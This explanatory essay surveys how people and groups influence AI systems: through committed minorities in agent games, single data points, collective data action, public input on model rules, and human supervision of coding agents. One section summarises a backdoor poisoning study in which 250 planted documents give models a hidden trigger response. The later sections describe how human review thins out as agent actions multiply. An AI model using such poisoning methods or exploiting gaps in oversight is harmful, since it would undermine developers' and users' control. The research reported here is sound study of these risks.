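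In a simulated group of 1,000 players, 241 committed players fail and 242 succeed if the game runs long enough. One more committed player decides the outcome at that threshold, like a vote that breaks a tie, but has almost no effect at other numbers. If every possible number of other committed players is equally likely, a person's chance of being the 242nd is 1 in 1,000, the same as their share of the group.

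Unlike in the simulated fish schools, the proportion needed does not shrink as the group grows. The uninformed fish had no direction of their own to give up, whereas the players in the naming game already had a name that was earning them money.

Centola and colleagues do not expect the 25% figure to hold everywhere. In the simulation, players who remember the last 100 names switch only when the minority reaches about 40%. If players like the new name twice as much as the old one, a minority of less than 10% is enough. Real conventions may also be harder to change than a name for a photograph because people become attached to them.

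### Committed minorities among language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a similar game with only AI agents. Each group contained 24 or 48 agents running on the same language model, and each agent could see a record of its own last few rounds. The agents chose between the letters Q and M. The researchers started with a group in full agreement on one letter, then made some agents always answer with the other.

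| Model | Agents in the group | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |

Groups that started without a convention tended to choose the letter M. All 40 Llama 3 groups settled on it, even though individual agents showed no clear preference in their first round. The preference appeared only as the agents responded to one another, so testing one agent alone would not have revealed it.

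A single committed agent could turn a group of 48 Llama 3 agents from Q to M, but the model already favoured M, so the agent's influence was smaller than the result suggests. Llama 3.1 groups moved from Q to M with no committed agents. Turning the Llama 3 group from M to Q took six committed agents, and for Llama 2, committed agents had to make up two thirds of the group.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have read about such games during training. They described the game to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game and repeating the letter as the best move after a match. Groups that agree on a letter might therefore be reproducing their training material. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*,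 answer that agents following this strategy would keep an established letter, yet committed minorities overturned it. This is a good answer for the reversals, but it leaves open whether agents would give way so easily if they had a task to do and a reason to prefer one answer.

### Whose words and ideas a mixed group adopts

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied groups of 24 people and AI agents. Agents made up 0%, 12.5%, 33.3%, 50% or 75% of the members. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired members at random and showed everyone the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces. Both partners described it in one English sentence, then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. People earned more money for higher scores. They knew a partner might be an AI agent, but not how many agents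 there were.

With three agents, the group's final descriptions were 8% more alike than those of the all-human group. With eight agents they were 23% less alike, and with 12 agents 14.5% less alike. Agreement recovered with 18 agents, but that group listed triangles and squares, whereas the group with three agents had settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit".

To find out whose words lasted, Chen and colleagues took the words that appeared in each of the last five rounds and counted who had used them in the first three rounds after each word first appeared. They adjusted for the number of people and agents, so a score of 0.5 means both used the words equally often per head. In the group with eight agents and 16 people, the agents scored 0.607. They describe this as agents contributing 60.7% of the final words, which overstates the agents' part. If every word had that score, each agent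 would have used the words about one and a half times as often as each person, but people would still account for more than half of the early uses.

Chen and colleagues scored ideas in the same way, after grouping sentences with similar meanings. With eight agents, the agents' score for ideas was about 0.36 (calculated from the published ratio of the two scores), so people's ideas still did better per head. With 12 agents, the agents' score for ideas was higher than their score for words. With 18, it reached 1, meaning that only agents had used the lasting ideas in the rounds after those ideas first appeared. The score adjusts for group size, so the six people had even less influence over the ideas than their small number would suggest.

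Chen and colleagues also compared each member's first and last sentences to see how far they had moved towards the other side's opening descriptions. With three agents, the agents moved further towards the people (0.82) than the people did towards the agents (0.58), though with so few agents the difference could easily be due to chance. In every group with more than three agents, people moved further towards the agents than the agents did towards them.

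The agents had two advantages over people. Their opening sentences were more alike, and they changed their wording less from round to round. They therefore acted somewhat like a bloc, though they did respond to their partners.

Whoever wrote the agents' instructions could change this balance, and so affect whose ideas lasted, without taking part in any conversation. In further groups with eight agents, Chen and colleagues told the agents either to keep their own style or to imitate their partners. Agents told to keep their style weakened agreement, but the weight of their ideas relative to their words more than doubled. When agents imitated their partners, this relative weight fell by 43%, with no clear change in agreement.

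People in groups with more agents agreed less with the final description. They also tended to rate it as more AI-led, though this trend was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.060). In groups where agents made up half or less, people said they were less willing to adopt a sentence if they thought an AI agent had written it. In groups with 18 agents, people said they were more willing to adopt such a sentence, even though they were the least satisfied with the result. They may have gone along with the most common description because it paid better.

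The experiment used only one group for each of the five shares of agents, and the group with 18 agents had just six people. An unusual group could account for part of the pattern. The weak agreement with eight agents is slightly better supported, because it also appeared in the two groups with altered instructions. It did not appear in a group whose agents used a smaller model, so the share of agents at which people lose the lead probably depends on the model. The participants came from Chinese universities and wrote in English, which may have made them more likely to borrow an agent's wording.

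### Why similar agents crowd one road

In the description game, members gained by becoming more alike. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, studied a game in which acting alike is costly. Each of N players chooses between two identical roads, and a road with n players on it takes

20 + 80 × n/N minutes.

If the players split evenly, everyone takes 60 minutes. If they all choose the same road, everyone takes 100.

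Each day, the players received a tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before. Fifty agents running on GPT-5.4 mini handled this tip well, and their journeys averaged 64 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues then added a warning that many drivers were expected to see the tip and switch to that road. The average rose to 95 minutes because about 96% of the agents used the same road day after day.

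All the agents ran on the same model and read the same warning, so nearly all of them avoided the recommended road because others were supposedly about to crowd it. As a result, that road stayed almost empty, and the next day's message recommended it again. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. Hardly any did, and the pattern lasted through all 100 rounds of the longest runs.

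The effect depended on the model. Under the same warning, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also shifted away from the recommended road, but their average journeys lengthened by only 3 and 5 minutes, respectively. GPT-5.4 mini no longer stuck to one road when Ezaki and colleagues turned on its reasoning, the step in which a model works through a problem before answering. A newer model, GPT-6 Luna, stuck to one road at its default reasoning setting even without the warning. The instructions told every agent to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged second-guessing.

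People did much better, with journeys averaging about 62 minutes over 40 rounds in 12 all-human groups of 20. Half the groups received the tip and warning and the other half received the previous day's travel times, but their results were almost the same. Some people regularly took the road that had been less crowded and others avoided it, so their habits largely cancelled out.

Another 240 people played in 24 mixed groups of 20, with eight groups for each number of agents. All of them received the tip and the warning.

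| Agents | People | People's average journey | Agents' average journey | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 minutes | 61.3 minutes |
| 10 | 10 | 57.2 minutes | 66.5 minutes | 61.9 minutes |
| 15 | 5 | 43.5 minutes | 80.2 minutes | 71.0 minutes |

The last row follows almost directly from the travel-time formula. If 15 agents take one road and five people take the other, the agents' journey takes 20 + 80 × 15/20 = 80 minutes and the people's takes 40. The people averaged 44 because they took the emptier road only about nine times in ten. They did not need to know how many agents there were. When agents made up a quarter of the group, people guessed on average that the share was 63%, and when agents made up three quarters, they guessed 69%.

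The human minority fared better but did not control the group's outcome. If 15 agents are on one road and four people are on the other, a fifth person who takes the emptier road has a journey of 40 minutes instead of 84. That choice changes everyone else's journey by only four minutes, shortening the agents' and lengthening the other four people's. The most the five people can do is all take the emptier road, which still leaves a 15 to 5 split and an average journey of 70 minutes. When there were only five agents, the 15 people could balance the roads and nearly did.

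Changing the message affected journey times much more than any one player could. When Ezaki and colleagues replaced the tip and warning with plain travel times halfway through some all-agent runs, the average journey fell from 92 minutes to between 67 and 74 within 20 rounds. Sending different messages to different agents also helped. In groups of 20 agents, journeys averaged 95 minutes when all received the warning, 71 when all received travel times, and 65 when five received the warning and the rest received travel times.

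Ezaki and colleagues measured costs for players in a game. If agents made such choices for customers, the people who had delegated the decision would have the 80-minute journeys. They might not notice this if they saw only the average for the whole group. The comparison between groups also has a weakness, because the researchers completed some of the mixed groups under rules they had amended after seeing early results.

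### A simulated online debate

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, simulated an online debate without human participants. Language models played 200 "human" users, based on the histories of real Reddit users, and other models played agents that always argued for one side. In a debate about abortion, where most of the simulated users held the view labelled "favor", the researchers added agents that argued against it. Adding five or 20 agents had no detectable effect. Adding 40 had an effect, and adding 80 or 160 had a larger one.

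This resembles the tipping point in the naming game, but the agents' visibility also mattered, not just their number. In a smaller simulation with 50 users and one opposing agent, 10.4% of users ended up opposed when nobody could see the agent's posts, and 42.9% when everyone could. One agent with a large audience had more effect than 20 agents did among 200 users. On a real platform, the operator's ranking system largely determines who gets such an audience.

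The results also varied widely by topic. Eighty agents raised opposition by 33 percentage points in a debate about capitalism but by only half a point in one about feminism. He and colleagues attribute this to weaker agreement about capitalism, but without the agents, more users favoured capitalism (89%) than feminism (80%). Nobody knows whether models playing Reddit users are as hard to persuade as real users, so the figure of 40 agents is not an estimate for any real website.

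### From small groups to large systems

Each member of a group of 24 makes up 4% of it, and a few lucky early choices can decide the result. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) examines how this changes with group size. The researchers measured how four language models choose between two words after different histories, then used those measurements to simulate groups too large to run on the models. In small groups, either word could win if it got ahead early. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word.

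That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words. With GPT-4o and one pair, the favoured word won 63% of the time in the smallest groups shown and every time in the largest. One agent's early choice may therefore change the outcome in a small group, but the model's own tendencies determine it in a large enough one. An experiment with 24 agents could greatly overstate the influence one agent would have among 100,000. Flint and colleagues simulated only agents that shared a model, so a mixture of people and different models might behave differently.

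A committed minority is also harder to assemble in a larger group. Centola and colleagues only had to tell a handful of helpers what to type. On a platform with a million users, a quarter is 250,000 people, who would have to find one another, agree on an aim and keep to it even when it put them at a disadvantage. The experiments measured what a minority can do once it exists, but not how often one forms.

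Players in the naming and description games also met at random, whereas people on real platforms mostly deal with friends, colleagues and accounts chosen by a ranking system. On those platforms, a minority might win over one community and never reach the next, or its influence might spread faster through a few well-connected members. Forty rounds of describing a tangram take less than an hour at the recommended pace, which leaves little time for people to tire of the agents' descriptions or organise against them.

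The players also could not replace the model, rewrite the daily message or vote on how many agents to admit, although the researchers could do all of these things. The experiments therefore measured the players' influence under rules that someone else had set.

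## What one person's data changes in a trained model

People can also influence AI systems they never deal with. Developers train models on text, pictures and records that people produced, so someone who reviews a film or publishes a novel may, usually without knowing it, affect a model that millions of others use.

A data point is one item in a training set, such as a film review labelled positive or negative. Its marginal contribution is the difference in performance between models trained with and without it. Let D be the rest of the training set, z the data point, and L(D) the error that a model trained on D makes on new examples. The marginal contribution of z is then

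L(D) − L(D with z),

which is positive if z makes the model better. This is the marginal influence of supplying the data point.

### How fast a data point loses its value

Measuring a marginal contribution directly means training a model twice. Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, did this many thousands of times with three types of model small enough to train quickly. They used records from a particle physics experiment (MiniBooNE), small photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) and film reviews from the website IMDB. For each data point they tested, they drew random training sets of 100 to 1,000 other points and averaged its contribution at each size. The expected contribution in a training set of size k was roughly

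c/k^α,

where c and α are constants that differ from one data point to another. Across the nine combinations of dataset and model, this formula explained between 93% and 99% of the variation in average contributions. The fitted value of α was most often between 1 and 1.5.

If α is 1, a data point's contribution falls to a tenth when the dataset grows tenfold. A review that lowers the error by 0.01 in a set of 100 would lower it by 0.001 in a set of 1,000 and, if the formula held that far, by 0.000001 in a set of a million. If α is 1.5, the same tenfold growth reduces the contribution to about a thirtieth. One person's data therefore tends to lose influence at least as fast as their share of the dataset shrinks, and often faster.

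Researchers have found that a model's total error often falls as ε + b/k^λ, where k is the number of training points, ε is the error that no amount of data can remove, and b and λ are positive constants. The slope of that curve shows that one more point reduces the error by about bλ/k^(λ+1) on average, so a single point's contribution shrinks faster than 1/k.

A contribution's value to society need not shrink as quickly. If the number of people using a model grows in proportion to its training data, a contribution whose effect falls as 1/k still does the same total good, as does a vote whose chance of being decisive falls as 1/N. If α is above 1, the effect falls faster and the total good shrinks too.

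Because α differs between data points, the points that matter most also change as the dataset grows. Suppose two points contribute equally in a set of 100, one with an α of 1 and the other with an α of 1.5. In a set of 10,000, the first contributes ten times as much as the second. For one type of model, Covert and colleagues found that α was lower for points close to the boundary between two categories. A rave review may add a lot to a small set of reviews but little to a large one that already contains thousands like it. A mixed review that is hard to classify may keep its value for longer.

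They also added 20 points at a time to training sets of 100 and 1,000, choosing the points either at random or by using the formula to predict which would help most at that size.

| Dataset | 20 random points added to 100 | 20 random points added to 1,000 | 20 chosen points added to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniBooNE | +0.44 | +0.03 | +0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | +2.01 | +0.04 | +0.17 |
| IMDB | +1.00 | +0.03 | +0.13 |

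The figures are average gains in accuracy, in percentage points. With ten times the data, the gain from random points was 15 to 50 times smaller. In the larger dataset, well-chosen points produced four to seven times the gain of random points, but still much less than random points had produced in the smaller dataset.

These results are averages, and the same data point can help in one training set and do harm in another. The training sets were also tiny compared with those used for language models. When Covert and colleagues extended their predictions for film reviews to larger sets, the real contributions shrank faster than their formula predicted, so the formula may overstate how much one person's data matters in a very large model.

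### How the rest of the data changes the result

Later work has paid more attention to what else is in the training set. *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026) points out that the usual scaling laws capture diminishing returns but measure data only by quantity, so a thousand copies of one review would count as much as a thousand different reviews. It also considers a law for repeated data, under which a model gains less each time it trains on the same item.

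A language model trains on small batches of examples, and each example pushes the model's internal settings in some direction. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) measures an example's influence by how far its push moves the model towards a target setting, minus a penalty. The penalty grows when other examples in the batch push the same way, so redundant examples count as less influential.

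*Under the Influence* (2026) tested a common way of tracing a model's behaviour back to particular training examples. The behaviours were chosen because they seemed likely to depend on specific examples, yet interactions between examples still played a considerable part. Facts were especially hard to trace. The models were small, so larger ones might give different results. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) argues that data affects models consistently across scale. That would make small models a better guide to large ones, though the size of a contribution's effect could still differ between them.

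Authors have sued Meta for training its language models on their books. According to *This Is How Meta AI Staffers Deemed More Than 7 Million Books* (2025), an expert witness for Meta said that one book changed a model's score on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06%, which was "no different from noise". Meta argued that none of the authors' works had economic value "individually, as training data".

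The figure fits what Covert and colleagues found, but it is weak evidence of what the books are worth together. Meta could make the same argument about every book in turn, but a model trained on no books would presumably be worse.

Benchmarks of general ability also don't measure what a model learns about the book. Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter* reports that researchers found one of Meta's models had memorised 42% of that book, but only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in a case against Meta.

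Even a famous book may add little to a model, because the model can learn about it from other sources. Jia and Nagaraj asked models to fill in missing names in passages from 12,916 books, some of which were in Books3, a collection of pirated books. According to *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, a critique of their study, they estimated that being in Books3 raised accuracy by 21% to 23% for OpenAI's GPT models and by 7% to 9% for several others, with no detectable effect for the smallest models. The gains were larger for less popular books, probably because the models had fewer reviews and summaries of them to learn from. An obscure author may therefore have little effect on a model's general ability but a considerable effect on its knowledge of their book.

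### A fixed number of documents

In October 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute that seems to contradict the idea that single data points have shrinking value. The researchers tested how many malicious documents someone would have to slip into a language model's training data to give it a hidden response to a particular phrase, in this case producing gibberish.

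Researchers trained 72 models in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns from data. The larger models trained on proportionally more ordinary text, so the malicious documents made up a smaller share of the total. A hundred malicious documents did not work reliably at any size, but 250 did at every size. Those 250 made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, about a twentieth of their share of the smallest model's. When the researchers halved and doubled the amount of ordinary text for the two smaller sizes, the number of malicious documents still mattered more than their share.

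Producing gibberish is a simple, low-stakes behaviour. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as bypassing safety rules, which earlier work found harder to produce. An attacker would also have to get the documents into the training data, and the hidden response would have to survive the further training developers do before release.

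The two results are compatible because they concern different outcomes. General performance depends on the whole dataset, and a new data point mostly repeats what the model has already learned from the others. The hidden response depends on a phrase that hardly occurs elsewhere, so adding ordinary text barely changes it. The 250 documents containing the phrase largely determine the response, however large the dataset is. The models behaved normally when the phrase was absent, so a test of general performance might show no effect from the documents.

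A small amount of data can also have a large, narrow effect without any hidden phrase. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added copies of a mathematics test to the web text used to train small language models of at most 344 million parameters. With a single copy, the models could reach a lower error on the test than the researchers' scaling law predicted for any amount of uncontaminated data. This does not mean that the models were better at mathematics, because they had already seen the test.

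### When users coordinate

Groups of users can make narrow changes to a model for their own purposes. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when some of a platform's users agree to change their data in the same way. They argue that one user of a large platform supplies too little data to change the platform's model systematically, but that a small group can. They call the smallest share of users needed for a given result the critical mass.

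One experiment used nearly 30,000 CVs from a platform for freelancers and a language model that tagged each CV with skills such as web development. A group added an unusual mark to its members' CVs and changed the skill label attached to them, so that the model would assign that skill to any CV with the mark. This worked consistently when the group controlled less than 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 of 25,000 CVs.

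Freelancers can usually edit their CVs but not the labels a platform attaches to them. When the group could change only the text, it needed about 10% of the CVs that already had the target skill, or 1% to 5% of all CVs, depending on the skill. Even then, the model included the skill among its predictions but did not reliably rank it first. A group's influence therefore depends on which parts of the data the operator lets its members change.

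Hardt and colleagues also derive a formula for the critical mass when members can change both text and labels. Let r be the share of ordinary data points that already carry the group's mark. If the platform's model makes the best possible predictions from its data, and all those ordinary points clearly favour a different label, a group can succeed in a proportion S of cases if its share of the data is at least

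r/(1 − S + r).

For a success rate of 90%, this is about ten times r. The table applies the formula to datasets of different sizes.

| Data points in total | Ordinary points with the same mark | Members who would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | about 100 |
| 100 million | 10 | about 100 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | about 10,000 |

The number of members needed depends on how many data points conflict with theirs, not on the size of the dataset. If the conflicting data grows in proportion to the dataset, the group must too. This is why such a small share can be enough here, whereas the committed players in the naming game needed about a quarter of their group to displace a name that everyone was already using. The formula implies that even one member would be enough if there were no conflicting data. Real models need more examples than that, and Hardt and colleagues found that groups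 had less success with models that had trained for less time.

Users can also withhold their data. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) discusses these "data strikes" as one of several ways to put pressure on a platform. The scaling law suggests a strike has to be very large to hurt a model's general performance. If the removable part of the model's error falls as 1/k^0.3, an exponent chosen for illustration, losing a random tenth of the data raises that part by about 3%, and losing half raises it by 23%. A strike could do more damage if its participants were the only people supplying a certain kind of data.

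### Promoting a song

In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested a less artificial aim, helping a little-known musician reach more listeners. They took a recommendation model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed and trained it on a public set of a million Spotify playlists. In their simulation, each fan added the same new song to one of their own playlists. The researchers then compared the share of other playlists for which the model recommended the song with the share of playlists to which fans had added it.

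A group with as few as 60 playlists could get a song recommended up to 25 times as often as its share of the training data would suggest. Sixty playlists in a million is 0.006%, so even at 25 times that rate, the song would be recommended for only about one playlist in 670. For a new artist, this could still be a large gain.

The position of the song in each playlist made most of the difference.

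| Share of playlists with the song | Ratio when fans placed it after the rarest song | Ratio when fans placed it at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 23 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 3.4 |
| 0.2% | 11 | 4.3 |

Small groups of fans did best when they placed the song right after one that few other playlists contained, because there was little competing evidence about what should come next. Fans who placed it at random needed a larger group to have any effect. Always putting it in the same position hardly worked.

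To find the rarest songs, fans would have to know how often each song appeared across the platform. Public streaming counts were a good substitute. A group with 1% of the playlists achieved over 85% of the effect it would have had with full information, and one with 0.1% achieved about half. The promotion had little effect on other songs and did not seriously harm any particular artist.

Nobody tried this on a live service, where the operator could notice the pattern and change its model. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner point out that a popular artist, or one person with many playlists, could use the same method. A star with a large fan base might gain more than the newcomers the method was meant to help.

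### Why coordination is difficult

The simplest experiments have one group whose members all follow the plan. *Sync or Sink* (2025) finds that a lot of noise in how members carry out the plan can cut a group's success rate from 100% to just under 60%. Other groups can also interfere. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), one group that was almost 100% effective alone fell to nearly 25% when a second group was active, although in other cases a second group helped. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) gives groups a way to estimate how well they will do even when they have only partial knowledge of the others' sizes and plans. This could help groups with compatible aims avoid interfering with each other.

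Potential members may also decide to leave the work to others. In Hardt and colleagues' model, joining has a cost, and outsiders get a fraction of the benefit. A self-interested person joins only if the group's success is worth more than the cost divided by the fraction of the benefit that outsiders miss. Suppose full success is worth 1 to a member and joining costs 0.2. If outsiders get half the benefit, joining is worthwhile once the group's success is worth more than 0.4. If they get 90%, success would have to be worth more than 2, which is above the maximum of 1, so joining is never worthwhile. Fans who enjoy helping a musician may join anyway, but freelancers who risk their income by altering their CVs have more reason to hold back.

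An operator can also limit everyone's influence on purpose. Differential privacy, the setting that *Crowding Out The Noise* examines, adds random noise during training so that the finished model hardly depends on any one person's record. This protects people whose medical or financial data are in the training set, but it also makes it harder for a small group to steer the model. People who want both privacy and influence may have to trade some of one for the other.

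### Public input into a model's rules

People can also influence a model through the rules its developer trains it to follow. Anthropic trains its models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023, it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to ask roughly 1,000 Americans what those principles should be. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe the project in *Collective Constitutional AI*. Participants proposed rules in an online forum and voted on one another's proposals. The researchers turned the proposals with broad support into a constitution, then trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's own.

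About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity and impartiality, and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age and disability, than the model trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well in tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious subjects, it was more likely to reframe a question positively than to refuse to answer. The two models reflected similar political views.

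A participant in this project could have far more influence than someone whose writing is one document among billions. A proposal that nobody else would have made could become a rule that affects all of a model's answers. But participants had this influence only because Anthropic invited them, and the researchers decided how to filter the proposals and turn them into principles. The model trained on the full public constitution was an experiment. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had taken one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights. The participants had no vote on which of their principles Anthropic used.

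## How closely people supervise AI agents in use

People who use AI agents have more direct influence than people whose writing ends up in a model's training data. They can tell an agent what to do, approve or refuse its actions, and stop it partway through a task. Most of the evidence on how often they do so comes from software development, where agents are most common.

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, reads files, edits code and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to identify the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 sessions and classify each by who made it. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

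Each user instruction led to about ten agent actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Users who seemed expert in the subject got about 12 actions per instruction, compared with five for novices. Experts therefore left more steps to the agent, but they were also about twice as likely to end with a result that tests or finished work could confirm. Delegating steps doesn't necessarily mean losing influence over the result. Counting decisions also gives them all equal weight, although one decision about execution, such as deleting a database to clear an error, can matter more than all the planning.

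### Approving and interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was steady, without a jump at each new model, so users' habits probably changed as well as the models' abilities.

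At the time, Claude Code by default asked the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

These figures could mean that people stop supervising agents as they come to trust them. Someone who approves everything in advance no longer sees each action before it happens, and even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interruption. Anthropic prefers the interpretation that experienced users switch from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. A new user who has to approve every action has little need to interrupt, because they can refuse the action instead.

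The extra interruptions are weaker evidence for the second reading than they appear. Users supplied missing technical information or corrected the agent in only about a third of interruptions, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more input. Since both figures are averages for people with similar experience, the extra interruptions could come mainly from users who still approve actions one by one.

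Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show carelessness. To test whether people would catch a dangerous command, the company paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

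An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6% (our calculation). The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers' low overall rate may therefore exaggerate how careless ordinary users are. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss and suggests that people stop reading requests when there are too many.

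Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of its individual requests. They may reject a plan just because they prefer a different design, so the two rates don't measure the same kind of care. Still, people seem to use their veto much more when they face a few large decisions than hundreds of small ones.

The agent can also pause to ask the user for clarification. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions give users a say they might otherwise have missed, but the model's training partly determines when it asks them.

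Outside Claude Code, Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. Some human involvement was apparent in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a human when they did not. Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, which is unusually easy to supervise because people can run a program and see whether it works. In law or medicine, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it, so the shift away from approving each step may be slower or riskier in those fields.

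### When output grows faster than review

In many companies, colleagues review each proposed code change before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this step at a software company whose technical chief had asked engineers to double their output with AI. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Code changes per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, although a more cautious estimate of the increase due to AI use is about 46%.

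The number of changes tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company made up the difference mostly with automated review.

| Share of code changes that received | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
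| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because there were 3.1 times as many changes, the number with a human comment rose by about two thirds, while the number that reached the product without review by another person rose about ninefold (both figures are calculated from these shares).

The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Perhaps the automated review caught as many problems as people had, or perhaps people hadn't been catching many. But the share of undone changes doesn't capture security holes or hard-to-maintain code. Review also teaches colleagues how the code works, and a team that no longer knows its own code may find it harder to change course later.

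*On Autopilot?* (2026) found a similar pattern in volunteer open-source projects, where most changes people made with AI agents closed without explicit review. About two thirds came from contributors who didn't own the code they were changing. Projects approved AI-assisted changes faster and with less scrutiny when they came from contributors with little ownership than when they came from core members. The opposite was true of changes people wrote without AI.

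### How many seconds each action gets

A simple example shows how quickly attention runs out. All the figures in it are arithmetic on invented numbers. Suppose one reviewer works eight hours a day, which is 28,800 seconds, and each agent takes 100 actions a day. With n agents, the reviewer has

28,800/(100 × n) = 288/n seconds

for each action. The last column shows how much the reviewer could check by spending 30 seconds on every action they look at.

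| Agents | Actions a day | Time per action | Share checked at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 288 seconds | 100% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 29 seconds | 96% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.9 seconds | 9.6% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.3 seconds | 0.96% |

A person can read a short command and think about it in 29 seconds, but can do little more than press a key in 0.3 seconds. If the reviewer spends 30 seconds on each action, they can check at most 960 actions a day, however many agents there are. Beyond ten agents, doubling the number of agents therefore halves the share of actions they check.

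A reviewer could keep complete operational control of a thousand agents, since one command might switch them all off. But the reviewer would need to know when to use that command, and can't read every action to find out.

### Anthropic's own agents

Anthropic runs agents on a larger scale than this example, and published figures on them in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screened every action before it happened. It examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total.

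Reviewing a billion decisions for ten seconds each would have taken more than 16,000 full-time human reviewers (arithmetic). Instead, a second automated system looked for problems afterwards. Mint reports that this system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further automated review, and that about 50 cases a week reached a person.

In the same month, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* quotes the company's definition of leading, which is that the AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic says Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. The definition doesn't specify how much of the agent's work the supervisor must read.

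According to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, the company later reported that by August 2026 agents were working about six times as many hours as the employees directing them, and 19 times as many in research departments. Even an employee who did nothing but supervise would have ten minutes for each hour of agent work at the first ratio, and about three at the second (arithmetic). NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* quotes an engineer who described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

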